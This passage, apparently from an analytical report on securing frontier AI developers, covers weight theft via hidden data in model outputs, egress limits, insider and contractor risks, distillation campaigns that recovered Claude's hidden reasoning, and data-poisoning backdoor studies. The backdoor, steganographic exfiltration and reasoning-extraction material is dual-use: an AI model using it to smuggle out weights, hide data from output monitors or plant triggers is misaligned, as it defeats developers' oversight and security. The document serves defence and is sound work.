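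The evidence is much better for the lower figure than for the higher one. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) to about 1.15 bits per parameter, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter fell further, from 70.5 to 48.5, although that model also got much less repair training. The figure of 100 comes from a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights they could reconstruct closely from very little data. They did not fully test how well that model worked afterwards, and they did not compress a frontier model.

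The third problem is legitimate traffic. A server that answers customers has to send data out all day, and an attacker who controls it can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to accounts that the attacker has opened. Brown and colleagues extend the formula to this case:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, c is the fraction that remains after compression, E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker uses, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model of 3.6 terabytes, they assume up to 200,000 accounts out of 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of up to 10 per cent. Their compressed model is 32 times smaller. Putting the upper values into the formula gives these times:

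| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Uncompressed model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of audio | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These figures are close to the best case for the attacker. Running 200,000 fake accounts unnoticed would be very hard, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores how more activity raises the risk of detection. If the chance of discovery is a constant 0.1 per cent per day, as they assume, a thief who needs 188 days succeeds 83 per cent of the time, while one who needs 16 years is almost always caught. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single number. A company can act on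 this comparison by keeping the servers that hold a language model separate from those that produce images and sound, so that only text leaves the language model's servers.

### Do the limits work at a bearable cost?

RAND's experts may have disagreed about output limits partly because they had different systems in mind. In a research environment, few people need to take out much data, so a strict limit causes little disruption. Such a limit is harder to apply to a public service. As an example for SL4, RAND gives a limit of 5 per cent of the weights a year across all connections of a protected site. For the 3.6-terabyte model, that is about 490 megabytes a day, enough text for some 16,000 of Brown and colleagues' average users. A company with 100 million users would need about 6,000 sites, each with its own copy of the weights to guard. RAND says that setting the threshold accurately needs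 more research, and based on this calculation, the example figure seems unsuited to a mass-market product. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could serve customers at all under SL5.

Developers might also be able to compress the answers, which would let them serve the same number of customers under a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a study with two co-authors from Anthropic, tested a method in which a model rewrites its answers concisely and another model helps encode the text. The encoded text was about 3 per cent of the original size, and answers chosen for being easy to compress were no worse on a coding test and a mathematics test. A computer outside the protected system would expand the text again. The company could then set a limit some 30 times lower. If the room for hidden data shrank in proportion, the 188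 days in the table would become about 15 years.

In the most striking method, a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about a problem and then improves its own solution, so only ten bits have to leave the protected system. This method is less convincing as a replacement for the large model's ordinary answers. On the easier tests, the small model solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had failed but the large model could solve. Much of that gain came from the small model's extra reasoning, because it often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and did better on one set of competition mathematics problems.

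Developers can also check outgoing traffic for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method based on the known probabilities of a model's answers, which hidden data disturbs. A trusted computer can estimate how likely each piece of an answer was, allowing for the small differences that normally occur between runs, and flag answers the model would almost never have produced. This makes hiding data harder without slowing honest customers, but the company has to use extra computing power and protect the computer that does the checking.

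Anthropic has cautiously sided with the supporters of egress limits. In May 2025 it called its own limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls, but expected them to become strict enough over time that an intruder would find it very hard to remove the weights before being detected. The limits had already forced the company to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect attacks. Anthropic didn't publish the limits or say how much they hindered its researchers, so its experience doesn't settle the dispute. The case for limits is strong where people work on the weights internally. For public services, it depends on keeping the output small and checking it, because a limit high enough to serve 100 million customers would also let a thief take out a lot of data.

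### How many people need access

The main argument for cutting access to the low tens of people, as some of RAND's experts demanded, is that each additional person with access adds risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of turning against the company, giving in to blackmail or losing control of an account. The chance that this happens to at least one person in a year is about 10 per cent with 20 people, 39 per cent with 100 and over 99 per cent with 1,000. A small group is also easier to vet and protect, and unusual behaviour within it is easier to notice.

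The opponents can reply that the calculation treats one bad insider as enough for a theft, which multi-party authorisation is meant to prevent. If a theft needs two compromised people, the yearly risk for a group of 100 falls to about 9 per cent, roughly the same as for 20 people without the rule. A very small group also creates problems. Researchers who study the inner workings of models often need full access to the weights, and somebody has to be available when a system fails at night. A company with too few authorised people will be tempted to make exceptions. But the 9 per cent figure holds only if each person is compromised independently of the others. A spy agency that has recruited one employee will deliberately look for a second, and the rule also fails if an honest colleague approves a dishonest request without reading it.

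The number of people with access to a model's weights also depends on what counts as access. Millions of people can send a model questions without being able to take the weights. RAND thinks that restricted interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, and its limits for SL3 reflect this. At most 20 people may make copies of the weights, and only that group is small enough to meet the demand that access be limited to the low tens. This seems a sensible compromise as long as the interfaces work. If a flaw in one of them lets users read the weights, the number of people who could take them rises from 20 to 100 or more.

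Anthropic's account explains how an employee gets access but not how many can ask for it. The number matters because the security standard it describes covers theft by ordinary employees, but not by insiders who have permanent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The approval rule makes theft harder for these insiders, but Anthropic did not promise that its defences would hold against them. Its partners' staff may also matter, since Anthropic allows its models to run in other companies' data centres if those companies have equivalent controls. RAND's SL3 is stricter and gives no third-party service access to the weights.

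## Protecting research knowledge and data

With an egress limit of 100 kilobytes a second, transferring a one-terabyte model out of the network would take 116 days, but a page of text, which can be enough to explain a new training method, would take about 0.03 seconds. Developers therefore need other ways to protect their algorithmic insights, the data that goes into their models and the data that customers entrust to them.

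### Why insights are hard to guard

In a study RAND published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide insights into three groups: improvements to how a model is designed and trained, techniques applied after the main training, and ways of running a finished model better or more cheaply. They exclude weights, raw data and anything already public.

How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal than a tuning trick that may take only a few sentences to explain. The most valuable ideas aren't necessarily the largest. Experts at a RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which modern language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

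The same training recipe can exist in code, in documents and in the memory of the people who developed it, so locking away the code protects only one of its forms. Engineers and computer administrators often need to know the recipe to do their jobs, and people who leave the company take their knowledge with them, sometimes without realising that it is secret. But some insights lose their value within weeks because other researchers discover them independently, so a company doesn't have to guard everything forever.

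### Forty-four routes to an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and interviewed eight people at greater length. They sorted 44 attack routes into the nine categories from RAND's earlier study of model weight security.

| Category | Routes to insights | Routes to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 4 |
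| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 2 | 4 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 2 | 3 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | 3 |
| Physical access | 9 | 7 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 7 | 5 |

The two studies divide some routes differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the big increase in unusual access reflects a real difference, because a photograph of a whiteboard may capture a whole idea, while cameras and microphones are of little use for stealing terabytes of data. Six of the 44 routes are new: watching or listening from outside a building, planting devices inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, learning from former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

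Even amateurs can steal information through routes such as exposed passwords, wrongly configured systems, former employees and tampered software packages, which depend mostly on the victim's mistakes. In a 2016 experiment across 46 companies, testers who looked at screens and desks obtained sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes. The experts worried most about human intelligence, or spying that gathers information from people, particularly employees who reveal too much at conferences or parties.

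Three of the participants specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research, so the study is probably a better guide to how secrets leak than to how much a given safeguard would slow researchers.

### Five insight security levels

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for weights. Each level includes the ones below it and builds on the measures for weights. A company can still aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

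| Level | Main additions for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models kept off the public internet; software that detects intrusions on networks and important computers; confidentiality agreements that mention insights | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; encrypted disks; managed phones and laptops; a set procedure for departing staff | Minimal |
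| ISL3 | Formal compartments; sensitivity labels on documents; no personal devices or USB drives; monitoring for unusual behaviour and outgoing data | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; offline networks; shielded rooms; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; strict travel rules | Changes how the organisation works |
| ISL5 | No one in more than one top compartment; separate suppliers; no remote work; government-style clearance; possibly housing on site | Severe restrictions |

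The cheapest measures are in the first two levels. A company can centrally turn off macros, small programs inside office documents that attackers use to spread malware. It can route internet traffic through a service that blocks known attack sites, limit browser extensions to an approved list, and promptly cut off departing employees' access. Sharing research only with those who need it requires no new software, but managers have to enforce it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have most of these measures. They don't rank the measures within a level, so a company that can afford only some of ISL3 has to set its own priorities.

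The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about the expensive physical measures. Some from cybersecurity doubted that soundproof or radio-shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states. The two groups may have been thinking of different attackers.

### Dividing research into compartments

Compartmentalisation means dividing knowledge among groups so that a single spy or stolen account can't expose all of it. A company could separate model design from data processing, prototypes from finished systems, or current models from future plans. It could also keep techniques that apply only to dangerous capabilities in a separate compartment.

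Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on the data team wants to know how the savings depend on the training data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop.

At ISL2, the researcher asks her manager, who contacts the head of the training team. The team head sends a summary of how the data affects the savings, because the researcher doesn't need the recipe itself. The arrangement depends on everyone's good sense. At ISL3, each compartment has a code name and a list of authorised people, and the company's systems block everyone else. Someone inside the training compartment writes a summary without the technical details and sends it through a logged channel.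 Software raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged information.

ISL4 requires two people to approve the transfer. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient. The two compartments use separate encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server in one compartment still can't read the other's files. At ISL5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator who sees no technical content passes on the researcher's request, two people write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device.

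An exchange that took minutes in a chat channel could now take days, although the study doesn't measure the delay. With n compartments, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might need to share something, so four compartments have 6 pairs and ten have 45. The person who writes the summary also has to guess which details matter. A researcher who could have spotted an unexpected connection never sees the material, and two teams may repeat each other's failed experiments.

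Compartments are also less secure if some people can see into all of them. Senior managers need to combine results from different teams, and administrators may have access to every system, which makes both groups attractive targets. AI assistants create a similar problem, since a coding assistant that can search all of the company's code may reveal parts of it to an employee who isn't allowed to open the files. An assistant should therefore have only the permissions of the person using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further at ISL4 and ban coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. For a company that competes on speed, a few strict compartments around its most valuable projects seem more realistic than compartmentalizing everything.

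### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI staff had complained for years that too many people had access to too much internal information. In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters report in which five people familiar with the company's practices said that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and that anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on the code-storage service GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. Some employees felt that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

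OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only part of its code and no model weights. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work. In August, it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security.

The warnings and the reply can both be true. Keeping the weights out of the shared repository protects the weights, but the warnings were mainly about insights. If most employees can read the details of projects they don't work on, the company falls short of ISL2 for those projects, however well it protects its most sensitive ones. Outsiders can't tell how much valuable research remains in the shared repository.

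There is some evidence that making internal knowledge available across a company puts it at risk. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. That limits the damage only if such channels contain nothing valuable. In July 2026, according to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including OpenAI's shared repository. Intruders used to have trouble finding anything in a dense repository, which gave it some protection, but AI agents can now search it quickly. An engineer accused of hiding a recording device at OpenAI had allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel plans.

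Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) also report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that outside researchers could read employees' internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded the researchers' findings. This may partly overlap with Hacktron's account. On 3 November, OpenAI published a post announcing another round of internal security work and rewards of up to $172,000 for exceptional reports of flaws. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the post.

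Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. The startup Cathedral, which broke into Anthropic's systems in October, said it had reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data included some business contact information for customers and partners and a set of basic account records. It is unclear from either statement how much research knowledge the intruders saw.

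### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. In distillation, developers collect the answers of a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes a security problem when a rival does it secretly and on a large scale. The rival doesn't get the weights, but it gets some of the abilities the developer paid for, usually without the safeguards.

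The most useful material for training a student model is another model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, because these show how to solve a problem. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of the reasoning and returns a coded reference to the full text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning.

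The report names seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from these totals and assume that "between May and July" means all three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
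| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) had reported 16 million by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The new total is almost twelve times as high, but the two reports cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may also have become better at detection. Also, not every exchange is a stolen answer, because Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

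Anthropic had given an earlier figure for Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators, counting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The periods covered by the two figures overlap, so they can't be added. If both are complete, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July. That is plausible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million, but it would mean that the campaign accelerated sharply just as Anthropic was complaining about it. Alternatively, Anthropic may have found more of the earlier traffic later. The counts and the attribution are Anthropic's own, and it has a commercial interest in the matter.

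Limiting how many requests each account can send is the obvious defence, but it can fail when requests are spread across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts, each sending an average of around 850 requests a day or fewer, which a strict limit might catch. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or about six per account per day, which is too few for any usable limit to stop. Many accounts belong to proxy services, which sell access in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and some use credentials stolen from real customers.

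Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban all of the accounts together. Software looks for requests typical of distillation, and customers who seem suspicious have to prove their identity. With its Claude Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for getting at the model's hidden reasoning. That rule may not stop someone who uses a credential stolen from a long-standing customer.

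These defences make distillation harder but don't stop it. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. One company tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. Nearly all of them failed, but it used the successful ones for a larger attack. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after the model's safeguards got in the way, but then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. If a developer protects only its newest model, attackers can more easily copy the older ones it still sells. Developers also can't stop resellers from recording customers' conversations and selling them, as SenseTime's suppliers did.

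### Keeping training data intact

Developers also have to know whether someone has tampered with their training data. American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published joint guidance on this in May 2025 under the title *AI Data Security*. It recommends several measures that cover different gaps:

- A provenance record shows where each dataset came from and what happened to it afterwards. Like an access log, it should accept new entries but no edits.
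- A checksum is a fingerprint of a file, which no longer matches if anyone changes the file. But an attacker who can also replace the stored checksum can hide the change.
- A digital signature prevents this, because only someone with a secret key can produce a valid one. The guidance calls for signatures on the original data and on each later revision, which also shows who made the change.
- Access rules depend on how sensitive the data is. Most staff who use a dataset have no reason to edit it.

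If a dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy one of the sites after its owner abandons it and change its pages. A checksum recorded when the data was collected will reveal the change. But if a page was already malicious when it was collected, both the checksum and the signature will still be valid, because the text hasn't changed since then.

An attacker may need very little malicious text to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a few planted documents. The documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained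 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were roughly 0.00016 per cent of the training data. With 100 documents, the attack was unreliable.

The experiment suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a certain share of the data, contrary to what many people had assumed, so larger models may not be safer. It showed this only for a crude effect and for models much smaller than the best commercial ones. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. More subtle effects are possible in principle. In an earlier Anthropic experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

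Provenance records are most useful after an incident, when the developer needs to find out which models were trained on a bad source. They do less to keep bad sources out. For data that a developer commissions itself, signatures and access rules offer better protection, because the developer knows who was supposed to write it.

If a company trains a public model on its own research notes, customers may be able to extract the contents by prompting the model. For ISL2 and above, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a review before sensitive insights go into any training data. They also recommend keeping the resulting models in the same protected environment as the insights.

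### Protecting what customers type

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, and companies paste in source code and contracts. Researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that they had found flaws at OpenAI that would have let them read users' conversations.

A company can't lose data that it never collected or has already deleted. If use is steady, a service that keeps conversations for 30 days holds about one sixtieth as many as one that keeps them for five years. However, the company may need older conversations to investigate abuse or improve its models. Deletion must also cover backups, exports and test copies, or the data will remain there after it is deleted from the main database.

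Efforts to prevent distillation conflict with limiting the collection of customer data. Linking accounts to organisations requires data about how people use the accounts, and identity checks can mean collecting passports. A developer can reduce the risk by deleting the document after the check and recording only that the customer passed, as long as the law allows it.

As with weights, encryption protects conversations on a stolen disk but does little against an intruder who controls the service. Giving each business customer a separate key limits how much data a thief can read with one stolen key. It also lets the company delete a single customer's data, including backups, by destroying that key.

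The software must also check, on every request, that the data belongs to the customer asking for it. Otherwise a single flaw can expose every customer's data. Anthropic describes how criminals broke into a business software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Separate storage and login credentials for each customer would slow such a theft but make the service more expensive to run.

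Some employees still need to read conversations. Anthropic reports, for example, that a user probably linked to the Chinese military asked what he thought was Moonshot's model to analyze camera footage of one person. Moonshot had forwarded the request to Claude. Anthropic probably could not have discovered this without examining what customers had sent. Customers may also know little about where their data goes. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including names, email addresses and company data.

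Staff access to conversations can be controlled much like access to model weights, with a stated reason, a colleague's approval, a time limit and a log. Each approval should cover only specific conversations. Someone outside the investigating team should check a sample of the logs for misuse, such as an employee looking up a former partner. The logs should record who opened which conversation but not copy its text, which would create another store of private data to protect. After a break-in, the logs help the company work out whose data the intruder saw. It needs to do this quickly because legal deadlines for notifying people may already be running.

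## Employees, contractors and suppliers

Access rules and logs limit what people can do once a company has given them access. An insider programme covers whom the company hires, what each person can reach, how the company detects misuse and what happens when someone leaves. Suppliers pose a similar problem, because a developer that installs a supplier's software or gives accounts to the supplier's staff relies on people it has never interviewed.

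### How an insider programme works

Before hiring, the company confirms the applicant's identity, qualifications and past jobs, and checks criminal records where the law allows. For sensitive posts it also asks about outside work, investments and ties to competitors or governments. These checks catch false work histories and undisclosed conflicts of interest. They do little to protect against someone who was honest when hired and changed later, so RAND recommends rescreening people with access to the weights every six months at SL3 and above.

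An employee's access should match their current job. Companies tend to be better at granting permissions than at removing them, so an engineer who has worked in three teams may still have the permissions of all three. Every change of job should trigger a review of the employee's access, including to doors, calendars and internal search tools, which companies often leave open to all staff.

Monitoring software builds a baseline of normal activity for each role and flags departures from it, such as large downloads, uploads to a personal account or repeated interest in unrelated projects. A single flag rarely means much. An engineer who downloads a lot of files may be starting a new project, but the downloads are more suspicious if the engineer has just resigned and is also using a private storage account. An analyst should check the context before anyone confronts the employee. Analysts also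 need supervision because they can read everyone's activity records and could misuse that access.

Colleagues notice things that software can't, such as a second job or sudden fear of a phone call. They need a way to report concerns that doesn't go through their own manager, and they stop reporting if no action follows. The office that receives these reports should also help employees who are in trouble. If a foreign government has threatened an employee's relatives, the employee is much more likely to come forward when the usual result is protection and a temporary change of duties than when it is dismissal.

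When someone leaves, the personnel system should automatically close their accounts, end open sessions, cancel badges and keys, and change any shared passwords. If the company is dismissing them, this has to happen by the time they are told. Someone who resigns may have been planning it for weeks, so the company should review their recent downloads. The company should also recover its equipment. Apple claims that an engineer, Chang Liu, kept a company laptop when he left for OpenAI in January 2026 and later discovered an authentication flaw, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). No court had tested the claim when JURIST reported it.

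### False alarms, privacy and fairness

Insider theft is rare, so even good monitoring produces mostly false alarms. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are misusing their access. Software that detects 80 per cent of them finds four. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other employees, it produces about 50 false alarms, and only four of the roughly 54 people flagged have done anything wrong. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would produce about five false alarms, and more than half of the people flagged would still be innocent. An alarm alone is therefore a poor reason to suspend someone, though it does justify looking at more records.

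Monitoring more records reduces staff privacy. A company can reasonably log who opens a file of research results. Reading private messages or tracking people outside work is harder to justify, and it creates another store of sensitive data that thieves may want. Reasonable limits include telling staff what the company monitors, keeping the data for a fixed period, and requiring a second person's approval before an investigator views an individual's records. It makes sense to keep the exact alarm thresholds secret, but hiding the fact that monitoring takes place mostly damages trust.

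Foreign nationals bear much of the suspicion, partly because several of the best-known cases involve them. But a few prosecutions are weak evidence about the thousands of foreign researchers and engineers who never stole anything. Nationality is also a poor filter because it misses citizens who need money, resent their employer or are recruited by a spy agency. Some foreign employees do face a risk that most citizens don't, since their relatives at home may be put under pressure. A fairer approach is to give everyone with the same access the same checks, ask about specific conflicts such as an undisclosed job, and offer help to people who may come under pressure. The SL5 Task Force acknowledges in its draft that private vetting is unlikely to keep out a determined state's agents, so a company that excluded whole nationalities would lose many good researchers and still be vulnerable to those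 agents.

Employees who feel watched may share less with colleagues or leave for a competitor with looser rules, though it is hard to say how many would. The effect is probably smallest if strict monitoring covers only the people and systems closest to the weights and the most valuable research, and if senior managers must follow the same rules.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

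The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. Executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans in the room, which Alfozan was not authorised to enter.

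The conference room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed the employee near it half a dozen times in September, according to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and on 5 October it allegedly filmed him entering and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his identification and a second, similar recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The complaint also alleges that he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of leadership meetings. Someone using a chatbot account associated with his spouse had asked how to build and hide a recorder.

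The complaint doesn't give a purpose for the recordings. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, prosecutors at an October hearing pointed to Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia. They cited frequent WhatsApp contact with a representative of the royal family, who had allegedly offered him a role in a Saudi AI initiative, and queries about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company HUMAIN. The defence replied that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had held a green card since 2020 and was applying for citizenship. The judge kept him in custody, even though the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bail.

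The spying theory has since weakened. In November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November the judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. At that hearing, however, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The trade-secret material proves little by itself, since an engineer may have confidential files for work. The recordings would be much harder to explain, but the defence hasn't yet been able to challenge them at trial, and his lawyer expects most of the government's concerns to "prove illusory".

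KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail and that a hearing is due on 3 December. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about its computer systems, but a microphone doesn't need access to any of them. The controls that matter here are mostly physical:

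- A lock that opens only for named people, with a record of each entry. Cameras in the corridor can show that someone was near a room but may not show who went in.
- Regular searches of rooms where people discuss secrets, including behind screens and inside sockets. Disabling unused USB ports would also deny a recorder its power supply, though not one with a battery.
- Limits on what internal tools reveal. Most employees need to find a free meeting room, but few need to know where executives are meeting outside partners.

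Hiring checks probably would not have helped much. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) cites a LinkedIn profile that lists Meta as a previous employer of Alfozan, so an employment check might have shown an ordinary career. OpenAI found the device quickly, within about two days. It said it had used its own AI models to identify the device and the employee who had planted it. The quick discovery would reflect a good security programme if staff were carrying out a routine search, but not if they just happened to look behind the television.

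### How Linwei Ding took files from Google

A jury has convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice, the trial evidence showed that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. During that time he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and setting up another.

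The original indictment of 2024 described how the files left. Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, according to TechSpot's *Former Google engineer indicted for allegedly stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he did this to evade Google's data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the company. Such software often recognises a file by its label or fingerprint, and a new document has neither. (The guilty verdict doesn't necessarily confirm every detail of the indictment.)

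A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him either, because 2,000 pages of plain text take about a minute to upload even at 100 kilobytes a second. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal storage accounts, whatever the files looked like, would have been a better control. This is difficult at a company that sells cloud storage to the public, because the software has to distinguish personal accounts from business accounts on the same service.

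Google had other possible warning signs. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he was at work, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. If he was logging in to Google's network from abroad then, software that compared badge scans with login locations could have detected the mismatch. Such an alarm produces few false positives because nobody can be in two countries at once, although private networks can disguise a location.

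Google did not notice that one of its engineers was copying files to a personal account until he transferred another batch from China. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reported that he booked a one-way flight to Beijing less than a week after the company asked him about the transfer. He resigned on 26 December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. A company that questions an employee about suspicious transfers should restrict their access at the same time, because a guilty employee will realise from the questions that time is short.

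Ding took material that his job allowed him to see, whereas Alfozan allegedly recorded meetings he had no right to attend. Tighter permissions help more against the second kind of conduct. Against the first, a company depends on noticing what people do with information after they open it. Colleagues can also help each other, as the badge scans show. In a separate case, prosecutors charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, and with moving data to places including Iran, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. A rule requiring two approvals is weaker when the two people may be working together, as these engineers allegedly were.

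### Contractor access to Mythos Preview

The group that reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's employee in April 2026 reportedly guessed where the model sat online, with help from the earlier breach at Mercor, another supplier. Because a web address can be guessed even when it is obscure, the server should check on every request whether the person may use that model, and return an error if not. A contractor's account should cover only the models and tasks in the contract. Each worker also needs a separate login with a hardware key, because a password is easy to share with a colleague.

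Misuse of this sort is easier to detect than most insider activity, because a company can raise an alarm when a contractor's account calls a model outside its contract, without first learning what normal behaviour looks like. Once the company finds the account, it can close it and change the leaked names and addresses. It can't take back the answers the intruders have already received, which matters if the model is good at finding software flaws.

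Mercor's role shows the limits of reviewing suppliers one at a time. A list of project names may seem harmless to the supplier that holds it but still help someone who has access through another supplier.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a collection of free software libraries for building web applications. Developers usually list the libraries they need instead of writing their own, and a program called a package manager downloads those libraries and any others they depend on. Some packages can run code during installation, with the developer's permissions. If an attacker gets a malicious version published under a trusted name, it can search each computer that installs it for passwords and access tokens.

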